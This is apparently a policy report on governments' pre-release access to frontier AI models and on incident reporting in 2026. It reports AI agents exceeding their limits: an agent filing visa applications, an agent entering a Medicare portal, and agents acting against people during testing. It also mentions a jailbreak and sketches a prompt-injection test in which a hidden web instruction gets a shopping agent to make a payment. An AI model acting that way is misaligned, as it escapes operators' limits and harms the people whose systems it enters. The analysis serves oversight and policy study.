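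The accord at first had no public timetable, but the signatories had agreed to one by early December, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters and relayed in Mediafax's *Casa Albă stabilește termene pentru companiile AI care au semnat acordul* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company should set up its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards, and its board committee should have met to review compliance. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but they don't define how thorough an audit has to be.

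#### Reporting security incidents

Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force, on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The task force made its first public intervention within a week, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing. The department processed none of them.

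On 9 October the task force said that AI companies must report security incidents involving their models and repair the damage. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, relays an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

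Eight days later, Clayton gave a television interview. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), the task force was still considering mandatory reporting requirements. If so, the 9 October statement was probably closer to a demand than a legal rule. The task force has 120 days to make recommendations, so its deadline is in February 2027. In November, it urged agencies to limit the liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a summary on the website of the software company Emergent. Limiting liability would give companies a better reason to report incidents than a warning alone.

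By mid-October the government had renamed CAISI again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and the federal cyber security agency, CISA, jointly published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that break the limits its operator has set. The definition excludes cases in which a hacker tricks the agent into doing so. The practices advise developers to give agents as little access as possible and to assume that agents will find any mistake in the set-up.

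No public report suggests that CAISI's five agreements have ended. But over the summer and autumn, the White House let the NSA decide which models pose a cybersecurity danger, left routine checks to auditors hired by the companies, and put a task force in charge of incident reporting. CAISI still tests models and writes guidance, but it has less influence over what happens after that.

### Dependable access or informal licensing

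Besides testing these companies' models, the federal government controls exports, a power it used in June 2026. It is also a large customer, and its agencies can investigate the developers. It can get results merely by asking, as when it asked developers not to give British testers new models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reports that the government reversed that request in October.

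Two weeks before a model's launch, CAISI might ask the developer for two more weeks to test it. As far as anyone outside knows, the developer would be free to refuse. But if it were bidding for a defence contract and needed the government's goodwill to sell abroad, it would probably agree to wait, even if no official mentioned the contract.

On one view, this is a strength. The Australian institute could make the same request and get no reply, but American developers can't easily move to another country and will continue to need the government, so they have good reasons to keep supplying models whatever the terms of the memoranda. The record gives this view some support. The first agreements remained in place under a president who wanted much less regulation, and three more developers joined. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that it doesn't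 see the agency as a burden.

Critics can reply that the developer in the example has, in effect, applied for a licence. A proper licensing law would state publicly what a model has to pass, give officials a deadline and let the company challenge a refusal in court. Informal pressure does none of this. A company in favour with the White House could get its model through in three days while a rival waits a month, and neither the rival nor the public could prove favouritism. A company that sees testers as gatekeepers also has less reason to tell them about weaknesses they have not found.

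The June order includes a clause meant to rule this out, which states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Officials therefore can't cite the order as legal authority to block a launch, but a company may still worry about its contracts. Another clause, standard in such documents, states that the order creates no enforceable rights against the government, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model can't rely on the order in court.

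Some law firms expected the voluntary system to become less voluntary. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted that it sets up substantial machinery. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) said that taking part might become an industry norm. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing for the 30 days in their release schedules. Law firms earn money from cautious clients, but their advice can also help bring about what they predict, because a large developer that doesn't leave a month for the government will look reckless if every other one does.

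CAISI is not publicly known to have blocked or delayed a launch, so "licensing" is too strong a word for how its agreements have worked so far. The task force's statement on incidents is closer to licensing, since officials announced an obligation and left its legal basis for later. CAISI can depend on access only while the president's staff want it to have it, because the leverage belongs to the White House, which can use it to help CAISI, help the NSA or keep foreign testers out.

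Some members of Congress would prefer an explicit legal duty to provide access. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before release, along with information about the models' training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model for cyber, chemical, biological and radiological dangers, and could extend the review by another 30 days. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model.

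That would effectively be licensing, though the bill has only reached the committee stage. But the bill would let a company release its model if the government misses its deadline, a protection that developers under informal pressure don't have.

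## Japan, Australia and South Korea: what followed the signatures

Japan, Australia and South Korea signed their safety memoranda with American developers between October 2025 and June 2026. Japan signed first, and its institute has since published a detailed account of its work, which consists mainly of guides, test tools and standards. In June 2026 the Japanese government gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the general public. But the government wanted the model for cyber defence, and press reports about the access did not mention the institute.

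### Japan's institute

J-AISI had about 30 staff in March 2026, counting part-timers, while the British institute had about 200, according to J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The report says J-AISI's staff work inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a public body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and that twelve ministries and agencies and five research organisations take part in the institute. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo, according to the institute's overview, *Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI)* (2026).

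J-AISI calls itself a "virtual organization" and admits that this makes it hard to respond quickly. It has to follow several sets of rules for handling information, which would complicate pre-launch testing because a developer will want to know whose computers its unreleased model runs on and who can read the results. Its many layers of governance would also be a problem, since testers with ten working days can't spend three of them waiting for a committee to decide.

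The institute also has little money. In a presentation titled *ベンチマーク構築プロジェクトへの期待*, Saito (2026), a Cabinet Office official, lists ¥380 million from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2024. He puts the British institute's initial funding at £100 million, or about ¥20 billion, more than fifty times as much. The ratio is rough because the two sums may cover different periods. Saito also lists "privileged access" to leading models among the British institute's advantages.

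Japan's AI Act, in full effect since September 2025, requires businesses to cooperate with government policy on AI. Murakami (2026), in *AISIの活動紹介*, names guidance, advice and information as ways for the government to deal with businesses under the act. This general duty to cooperate is much weaker than a power to demand a model two weeks before its launch. The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026) lists J-AISI's official duties as researching safety evaluation and standards, studying how to carry out evaluations, and working with foreign institutes. These duties don't include testing models before launch.

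### Guides, test tools and standards

Most of J-AISI's published work is for companies that use AI models or build products on them. One guide sets out ten perspectives for evaluating a system, including fairness, privacy and security. Another explains how to run a red-teaming exercise. J-AISI expanded it in March 2025 with detailed procedures and sample reports from a trial on a prototype.

In September 2025 the institute turned the guides into free software. The program runs automated tests on a model and includes questions for a person to answer, such as whether the company properly tracks where its data came from. Murakami's design reuses open-source tools for the automated tests, including Inspect, which UK AISI developed. Japan could adopt this British software without any developer's permission, but it still needed models to test.

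A supplier of hospital software could use all this to check whether its chatbot leaks patient records or gives dangerous advice in Japanese. J-AISI has working groups on healthcare and robotics that look for such uses, and more than 30 organisations take part in its working groups overall. Its staff also help write international standards, including ISO/IEC 42007, a framework for checking whether AI systems meet agreed requirements. If buyers start asking for certificates, the standards work could affect many more products than a few tests on unreleased models would.

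The status report, published five months after J-AISI signed its memorandum with Anthropic, records the signing but no joint work that followed. It also mentions exchanges of opinion with unnamed overseas AI companies. Its section on the future notes that the British and American institutes evaluate models with private companies, and concludes that Japan "needs to explore cooperation to conduct AI safety assessments". Judging by this wording, J-AISI was probably not yet testing Anthropic's unreleased models.

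J-AISI signed its memorandum with OpenAI two months later. As of August 2026, the signing was still the latest entry on the Japan AI Safety Institute's list of international activities. The list includes joint exercises with other institutes, including one on testing models in different languages, but no test of an unreleased model. J-AISI may have run such a test without disclosing it, since British ministers also keep much of their institute's testing confidential.

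### Plans to copy the British institute

On 19 December 2025 Japan's prime minister told ministers to strengthen J-AISI and to aim for a staff of 200, as at Britain's institute. On the same day, a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) proposed that developers from around the world should commission J-AISI to evaluate their frontier models before announcing them. Saito reproduces both texts. The committee expected the institute to rely at first on other public bodies and private organisations, and to build its own technical capacity later. It also wanted J-AISI to sign cooperation agreements with the leading developers, so at least some politicians saw the memoranda as a step towards testing before release.

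The government's AI plan of 23 December called for J-AISI to double its staff immediately. In May 2026 Murakami said the institute still planned to grow from 30 people to 60 and was working towards being able to evaluate AI itself, as UK AISI does. J-AISI attributes its difficulty in hiring to a general shortage of AI specialists and limits on civil service pay and conditions.

J-AISI has shown some signs of progress. In March the institute's office had six teams, none named for evaluation, but the overview dated July lists three, including one for evaluation and research. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that a draft revision of the national plan, released on 19 June, gave J-AISI a larger role in evaluating advanced models. The cabinet adopted the revised plan on 14 July. Jiji Press' *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the plan calls for work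 with foreign government agencies and AI developers to strengthen the country's defences.

### Who got Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first shared it mainly with American companies. Japan then spent about two months trying to get access. On 13 May the newspaper Nikkei reported that the country's three largest banks, MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui and Mizuho, would probably be the first Japanese companies to get it (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026).

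Two days later in Tokyo, Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global affairs, met Masaaki Taira, who leads the LDP's work on cyber security. Taira said Sellitto hoped to cooperate fully with Japan's measures against cyber attacks, according to Jiji Press' *Anthropic Executive Vows to Cooperate with Japan on Mythos* (2026). The Nation's *Japan to receive early access to Claude Mythos AI model from Anthropic* (2026) reports that by 22 May officials expected access within two weeks.

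On 2 June Anthropic announced that it would extend access to Mythos to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that the Japanese government and several financial institutions were among them. Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure, and the government did not disclose whether any companies outside finance had gained access. Taira urged the government to find a way to cover the other industries. OpenAI had also signalled that it would supply Japan with a comparable model.

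All of this access was for defence. A bank with Mythos can use it to find and fix vulnerabilities in its own software. A safety institute, by contrast, wants to know how far an attacker with the same model would get into someone else's network, and whether the safeguards would stop the attack.

It is unclear whether J-AISI also had access. Asia News Network names only the National Cybersecurity Office, which was to work with companies on repairs. That office is one of the twelve government bodies taking part in J-AISI, so it could have shared the model or its findings with the institute. But less than two weeks before the announcement, Murakami told an audience that models like Mythos needed practical testing of their cyber abilities and that UK AISI was already doing it. She didn't say J-AISI had done the same.

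Even if the institute joined on 2 June, it would have started eight weeks after Anthropic's launch, well after UK AISI had published its first results.

### Australia's unfinished institute

The Australian Government seems to have announced its institute in November 2025, the date Murakami gives for the institute. On 25 May 2026, the government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) still described the institute as "currently being established", so it was not yet complete when Anthropic signed its memorandum on 1 April and agreed to work with it. If little testing followed in the first few months, that was hardly Anthropic's fault.

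Ayres and Charlton did not report any test in progress when they announced the memorandum. The agreement with Britain in May covered future work and should give Australian staff access to British methods and joint research while they build their own team. An early test could have taken place without an announcement, but an institute still building its team would have had trouble meeting a developer's security requirements.

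The government's November 2026 plan to make independent evaluation compulsory would strengthen the institute's position. It would also increase the need for staff who can tell a thorough evaluation from a superficial one, especially if developers can choose their own evaluators.

#### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported this to the government on 10 September, at least ten weeks later. Australia's published memoranda are with Anthropic and Microsoft, so they create no expectations of OpenAI. If OpenAI had signed the same text as Anthropic, it could still have chosen when to report.

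To get such news sooner, a government would first have to agree with the developer on what counts as an incident. If the agreement covers only serious harm, a company can decide that an agent that entered a health portal but copied nothing doesn't qualify. The American agencies' definition of a "control incident" is a better start because it doesn't depend on damage. But a health agency would also want to hear about agents tricked by hackers, and about agents in training or internal tests, since their intrusions put the portal at the same risk.

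The deadline should probably run from the moment the developer discovers the incident, since nobody can report what they haven't noticed. The two dates in the Medicare case do not show when OpenAI noticed. Its monitoring may have been poor, so that it found out only on 9 September and then reported promptly, or it may have detected the incident in June and waited months to tell the government. An agreement could require the developer to give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that officials can distinguish slow detection from slow reporting, and to keep the logs that prove the date of discovery. It could also allow a short first report within a day or two, with the full account to follow, because engineers may need weeks to reconstruct what an agent did.

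Someone also has to be available to receive the report. The agency that runs the portal needs it first, to fix the vulnerability and check patients' records. A cyber security agency needs it to look for similar intrusions elsewhere, and the safety institute needs the technical details, including which model was involved and what it was trying to do. If an agreement names only the safety institute, an urgent warning could go to an office with nobody on duty at the weekend.

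Developers' lawyers may ask that an early report not count as an admission of guilt, and that the government not publish details that would help attackers. Officials can reasonably grant much of this in exchange for faster reporting, but a promise to keep every incident secret would prevent patients from learning when their own records were involved.

In a memorandum these terms would still be voluntary, but they would set a deadline, and officials could see whether the company met it. A law would also cover developers that hadn't signed a memorandum. That matters more for incidents than for research cooperation, because the government doesn't choose which developer's agent gets into its systems.

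### South Korea's planned tests

Murakami dates South Korea's institute to November 2024, a year before Australia's. The science ministry's memorandum with Anthropic grew out of a meeting between the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, and Amodei in India in February 2026. DigitalToday reports that the ministry plans to assess how people could misuse models in a Korean-language setting and to analyse how AI affects cyber attacks and defence. The two sides also agreed to look for AI vulnerabilities, including in the financial sector, and to share information about threats.

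The Korean-language tests are the easiest of these plans to carry out. For example, the institute could write 400 requests for help with fraud and give each one to a model in English and in Korean. If the model gave useful help 8 times in English (2%) and 40 times in Korean (10%), the gap would be very unlikely to be chance, and the developer would have a clear reason to improve the model's training in Korean. If the institute used an ordinary account, the developer might suspend it for sending 800 requests about fraud.

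The institute would still need people who can write natural Korean, because the model may misunderstand requests that read like clumsy translations, and testers could mistake a confused answer for a safe one. It would also need someone who knows how fraud works in South Korea to judge whether each answer would help a criminal. Anthropic or UK AISI could hire such people, but the Korean institute should find it easier, so it has something useful to offer a developer in return for better access.

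In the planned red-teaming of autonomous agents, testers could hide an instruction in Korean on a web page and see whether an agent asked to compare prices obeys it and sends a payment. They can run this test on a released product, but running it before release could let them find the fault before any customer loses money.

The June announcements describe these exercises as plans, give no results, and do not report any test of an unreleased model. The institute may have run such tests since then, or privately. It stayed in close contact with other testers. In July the international network of institutes met in Seoul, where members compared problems they had encountered in evaluating agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

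### Canada, Singapore and India

Singapore set up its institute in May 2024 by giving the job to the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Canada set up its own that November. Murakami groups both with South Korea as countries that rely on open-source tools and the research community, and contrasts them with Britain and the United States, whose governments built their own ability to test. The contrast is a little too neat, since UK AISI gives away much of its software, but it describes Singapore's public work fairly well. Singapore provides tools for testing language models and runs an international red-teaming challenge. J-AISI took part again in January 2026 and brought private Japanese security companies.

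Both countries belong to the international network, which had completed its first guidance on best practice in evaluation by July. Members can use the guidance to evaluate any model they can access, but it doesn't give them access to models.

India is not one of the network's ten members, but the network published a joint document at India's AI summit in February 2026 on where its members agree about evaluation. Australian officials arranged to meet OpenAI at the summit, and Bae met Amodei there. Anthropic has offices in India, Japan, Australia and South Korea, so the Indian government also has a local contact at the company.

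### Technical capacity or bargaining power

One explanation for Britain's better access is that its institute is better at testing. Anthropic has written that governments' deep expertise in cyber security, intelligence analysis and threat modelling is helpful when combined with knowledge of machine learning. UK AISI could offer that combination in 2025, while J-AISI, with 30 people and a mandate for standards, mostly could not. Japan's government seems to accept this explanation, since it has set the size of the British institute as its target for J-AISI.

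But an institute's capacity is partly a result of its access to models. UK AISI began testing Google DeepMind's models in November 2023, the month it opened and long before it had 200 staff. Researchers are more willing to accept a civil service salary if they can work on unreleased models, and they get better at testing by doing it. Japan has to hire testers before it can give them such models to work on.

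Bargaining power better explains the access of the American institute, which gets models with much less money than the British one. It may also have helped the European Union, which has a very large market and a binding law on AI, either of which would encourage a company to cooperate. AFP's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that the agency was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, after negotiations between Brussels and Anthropic. But Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so even the EU was not testing the latest version.

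Despite its capacity, UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before launch either. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* described this as the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model.

Yet bargaining power poorly explains the difference between Britain and Japan. Their economies are of similar size, and the American developers are based in neither country. Japan also has an Anthropic office and big banks that would make good customers. If access to models for testing depended on market size, J-AISI should have received about as many as UK AISI.

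The governments also seem to have wanted different things. Britain asked for models to test from the start and built an institute to test them. In its memorandum with Anthropic, J-AISI asked for information about methods, and it may well have received that. When Japanese politicians and banks pressed for Mythos in May 2026, they wanted to protect their systems, and they gained access within weeks. Japan may therefore have had more bargaining power than its institute's record suggests, and used it to protect systems rather than to obtain models for testing.

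The next few years could help distinguish between these explanations. If J-AISI grows to 60 or 200 people and then gets a model before launch when it asks for one, capacity was probably the main obstacle. If developers still refuse requests from a much stronger J-AISI, bargaining power will look more important.

An institute can also be useful without early access. Most Japanese or Korean users harmed by AI will probably be harmed by a product already on sale, in their own language. British testers are unlikely to find out whether a care robot misunderstands an elderly woman in Osaka, but J-AISI's guides might help its manufacturer find out. A few weeks' delay is usually tolerable for such faults, because the developer can correct the product after the first complaints.

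The delay matters much more when a dangerous ability improves suddenly. Good guides and Korean-language tests cannot show what an unreleased model would do with its filters off, and they give a bank no extra time to prepare. In April 2026, a Japanese bank that wanted to know how dangerous Mythos was had to rely on Anthropic's own account or the results from London.

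## When the developer's home government intervenes

In April 2026 a Japanese bank could at least read the British results on Mythos Preview. Five months later UK AISI had no results to publish on Anthropic's latest model, because Anthropic had released it only to American organisations. The US government had already shown, through a legal order to Anthropic in June, that it could keep foreigners away from a new American model. By late September it had also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from British testers. Both companies had memoranda with Britain, but neither memorandum contained anything UK AISI could invoke against the US government.

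### The June export order

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had received a letter from the Commerce Department containing an export control directive. According to the company's account, quoted in *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026), Anthropic had to cut off "any foreign national" from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer, including Americans. The quoted wording did not require a complete shutdown, but that was probably the only quick way to comply, because an online service rarely knows the nationality of everyone who uses an account. Four days later, according to Westminster Brief, a peer told the House of Lords that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes.

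American export law helps explain why the order covered Anthropic's own engineers. It generally treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a "deemed export". Giving a British engineer in San Francisco access to such technology is therefore generally treated as an export to Britain, as it would be for a British tester in London.

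The government said it acted because it had "become aware" of a jailbreak that bypassed the safeguards of Fable 5, the version for the general public. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that Anthropic disagreed and called the problem "minor". The company argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new launches. The joint testing of 2025 supports that argument, since British and American testers kept finding weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards while both companies went on launching products. But the government may have thought the stakes were higher this time. Solicitors Journal's *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (2026) notes that Anthropic had built Fable 5 on the same model as Mythos 5. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for about 50 approved organisations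 because of its hacking ability. Outsiders can't judge the dispute without knowing what the jailbreak allowed users to do.

More than 80 cyber security leaders, including Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order and enforce its rules "transparently and fairly". Limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. The approved users of Mythos 5 were looking for software flaws to get them fixed before criminals found them. These users lost the tool when Anthropic switched the model off, while criminals kept whatever models they already had.

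The Dutch government was less worried. In an answer to parliament that berthub.eu reproduces, it cited independent research showing that other models can find vulnerabilities too, so defenders often don't need a frontier model. If that is right, the order harmed defenders less than the letter implied. A safety institute still needs access to Mythos 5 itself, because it can't find out how dangerous the model is by testing a different one.

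The US government later lifted the controls, which ITPro attributes to tighter safeguards and Anthropic's offer of more early access for the government. The government therefore seems to have ended the dispute with better access to Anthropic's models than before, whereas a foreign institute with a memorandum has no comparable threat to make.

The order may have interrupted UK AISI's testing. The institute had access to both models before their release, and the order's wording presumably covered most of its staff from 12 June. But it was running Mythos 5 in late July, when the model's agents acted against real people online, so any interruption lasted about six weeks at most.

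### From an order to requests

Later in June the White House got a similar result by asking. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing one unnamed source, that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to government-approved partners. CNN's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) reported that OpenAI had agreed, and cited an unnamed source who said that OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos.

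OpenAI's main rival had lost its two newest products less than two weeks earlier, so OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. Its executives told reporters that the voluntary process in Trump's June executive order did not exist yet. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* described an odd interim period in which working with the government on a launch "doesn’t seem all that voluntary".

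By August the government also seemed to have a say in who got early access. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report, based on two unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the partner lists of Project Glasswing and of Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quoted an American official who disputed this, saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Both accounts could be narrowly accurate if the companies were free to refuse but never did.

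### Anthropic withholds Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September. In its announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the company described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. This coordination suggests that Anthropic was not choosing its partners freely.

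*Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 9 September that Anthropic had declined to submit the model to UK AISI. According to ITPro's account of a Financial Times report, British officials were worried about a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. The Cabinet Office was more positive in public and pointed out that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week.

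Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to the Commons Business and Trade Committee that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the passage in which UK AISI cited Anthropic's statement that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The statement did not include a reason for the decision, and Bloomberg had reported that Anthropic gave the institute none.

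De Zoete also defended the institute's wider access. Mint quotes him as saying it could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". He seems to have meant that if one company's model can take over a network, its rivals' models soon will too, so testers can miss one model and still warn the government in time. This argument is reasonable for capabilities but weaker for behaviour and safeguards, which differ between companies. For example, Mythos 5 took far more unauthorised actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in UK AISI's July incident, though the runs were not independent.

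### The September request

On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Reuters, Politico cited an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard. Neither government published the request, both companies declined to comment, and the White House did not respond.

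The senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and described this as "our policy with every new frontier model". Business Standard called it a change of policy. The official could still have been right, because British tests of earlier models might have followed American ones without outsiders noticing.

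According to Politico, the White House wanted American testers to go first and British testers to wait. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* later called this a ban, and a delay can have the same effect as a ban when a model's launch date is fixed. If a developer sets aside 20 working days for outside testing and the American review takes 15, the British get 5. If the review takes all 20, they get none unless the developer postpones the launch.

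According to a Politico article relayed by the Greek news site Enikos, the companies had to choose between shutting out UK AISI, one of the world's best-resourced testing bodies, and annoying the White House. The institute could offer them free expert work and a credible test report, but the White House could affect their exports and federal contracts.

### The October reversal

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times.

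In an on-the-record speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said the government had been working with the Americans and the developers "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. He credited talks at the United Nations in New York and a gathering of AI developers that King Charles had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. Saying "retain" let him avoid acknowledging a wider loss of access, which ministers had never confirmed.

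His speech is good evidence that British testers had access to new models, but weaker evidence of what Washington agreed to. Without a published text, outsiders can't tell whether the White House dropped its policy, made an exception for Britain, or approved only the models then waiting. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes the result as "preferential access" for UK AISI, which suggests an exception. If so, the institutes in Japan, Australia and South Korea have no public assurance that they would get the same treatment.

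Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Politico had reported that the request went to OpenAI and Anthropic, so a test of a Google model doesn't show that either had resumed sharing. Better evidence that OpenAI had resumed came in December, when UK AISI published its test of GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards disabled. OpenAI presumably supplied that version, though it may have done so after the launch.

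For Anthropic there are only general statements. In *USA* (Reed and Elmore, 2026), a written parliamentary answer of 3 December, the minister Chris Elmore said that UK AISI "continues to test the world's most capable models prior to their deployment" and maintains a strong relationship with Anthropic. The Conservative MP David Reed had asked whether the foreign secretary had talked to the Americans about Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model, and about proposals to let the US government halt AI development temporarily. Elmore replied that G7 foreign ministers had discussed AI safety in November, but did not say whether either subject had come up.

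The next day Pip White, who runs Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, wrote to a Commons committee that the company looked forward to continuing its work with UK AISI on the safety of its models (White (2026), in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). Neither White nor Elmore mentioned Mythos 5.1.

The evidence for these events varies a good deal:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
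|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department orders Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, quoting the department's letter |
| By 25 June | White House asks OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners | Unnamed sources of Axios and CNN |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 to US organisations only | Anthropic's announcement and de Zoete's letter |
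| By 24 September | White House asks OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models from British testers until a US review | Two unnamed sources of Politico and an unnamed British official |
| By 11 October | White House reverses the request | The Telegraph, then Narayan's speech |
| 12 October | UK AISI is testing new models, including Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, on the record |
| 3 December | UK AISI continues to test models before deployment | Elmore's written answer |

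### Dates that don't fit together

The 17-day figure that some accounts give for the interruption is the time between Politico's report and the Telegraph's. The White House made its request before the first report and may have dropped it before the second, so the real interval was probably longer, or at least different.

Press reports disagree about when the intervention began. LBC, relaying the Telegraph, reported that the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1, which would date the request to 1 September or earlier. The Russian newspaper Kommersant dated the American decision to late September but also wrote that Anthropic restricted Mythos 5.1 after the request. These claims can't both be right, because Anthropic had restricted the model from its first day. Kommersant may have confused the request with the first report of it.

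An early date for the White House request must be consistent with UK AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra, which took place before OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September. American testers may have finished with Astra first, leaving OpenAI free to share it. UK AISI may also have received the model before the White House asked, or the White House may have approached Anthropic first and OpenAI later.

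Another explanation involves the approval of partner lists, which CNBC reported in August. Mythos 5.1 went to members of Project Glasswing, so if the government had approved only American members for that model, Anthropic would have left out UK AISI along with every other foreign organisation. The request about British testers could then have come later in September. This fits Anthropic's announcement, the Astra test and Kommersant's date, but contradicts the Telegraph's account as LBC relays it. If the senior official was describing a standing policy, there may have been no single request with a single date.

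It is less clear whether the request covered Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which both came out on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. Kelly wrote that the White House had asked the companies not to share these models in particular, and counted Opus 5.5 as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Other accounts of Politico's article mention only "new" models, and neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. The timing makes the link plausible, but Kelly may have inferred it. If UK AISI did miss the early tests, it could still have opened ordinary accounts once the models were on sale, with the usual limits on such accounts.

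No public statement shows whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. When reporters asked Narayan about access in October, he did not say that it had. Even a complete reversal would not guarantee that the institute would get the model, because he described access to models before release, and Anthropic had already released this one to its American partners.

### Why a contract would have helped only partly

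The US government is not a party to the memorandum between Britain and Anthropic. Anthropic must follow American law whatever it has promised anyone else, so even a binding contract would not have protected UK AISI from the June order.

Even an enforceable contract to deliver a reduced-safeguard model to UK AISI might not secure access if a US export directive arrived just before delivery. The developer would break American law by delivering the model. If it didn't deliver, it would probably rely on a clause that excuses a party when a new legal restriction prevents it from doing what it promised. After the June order, *Solicitors Journal* advised lawyers to review such clauses, including those on export controls and suspension. Without such a clause, a court might award UK AISI damages months later, but it could hardly get the testers a model that was in an American data centre.

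A contract would be more useful against an informal request. As far as is publicly known, the White House's request in September did not make it illegal to share a model, so a developer with a contract could have replied that it was legally obliged to provide access. A memorandum doesn't support that argument, because the published British texts are expressly "not legally binding". The White House could still have issued an order, but it would have needed a legal basis and had to accept the publicity.

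Anthropic had to announce the June order at once because customers wanted to know what had happened to the products they used. The September request became public only because officials talked to reporters, perhaps more than three weeks after Anthropic had begun to act on it. Without a public announcement, an institute that does not receive a model may not know whether the company or its government is responsible, and therefore whom to lobby.

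Export controls on software have failed before. *Solicitors Journal* describes how the American government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and the software spread around the world anyway. Closed frontier models are easier to control because they run on the developer's servers, where the developer can cut off a user, and because most people lack the hardware to run a stolen copy. Open-weight models are more like the encryption software. The security review that the White House prepared in August covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The American government therefore has the most control over closed models, which are also the ones foreign testers most need permission to test.

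### The American case for going first

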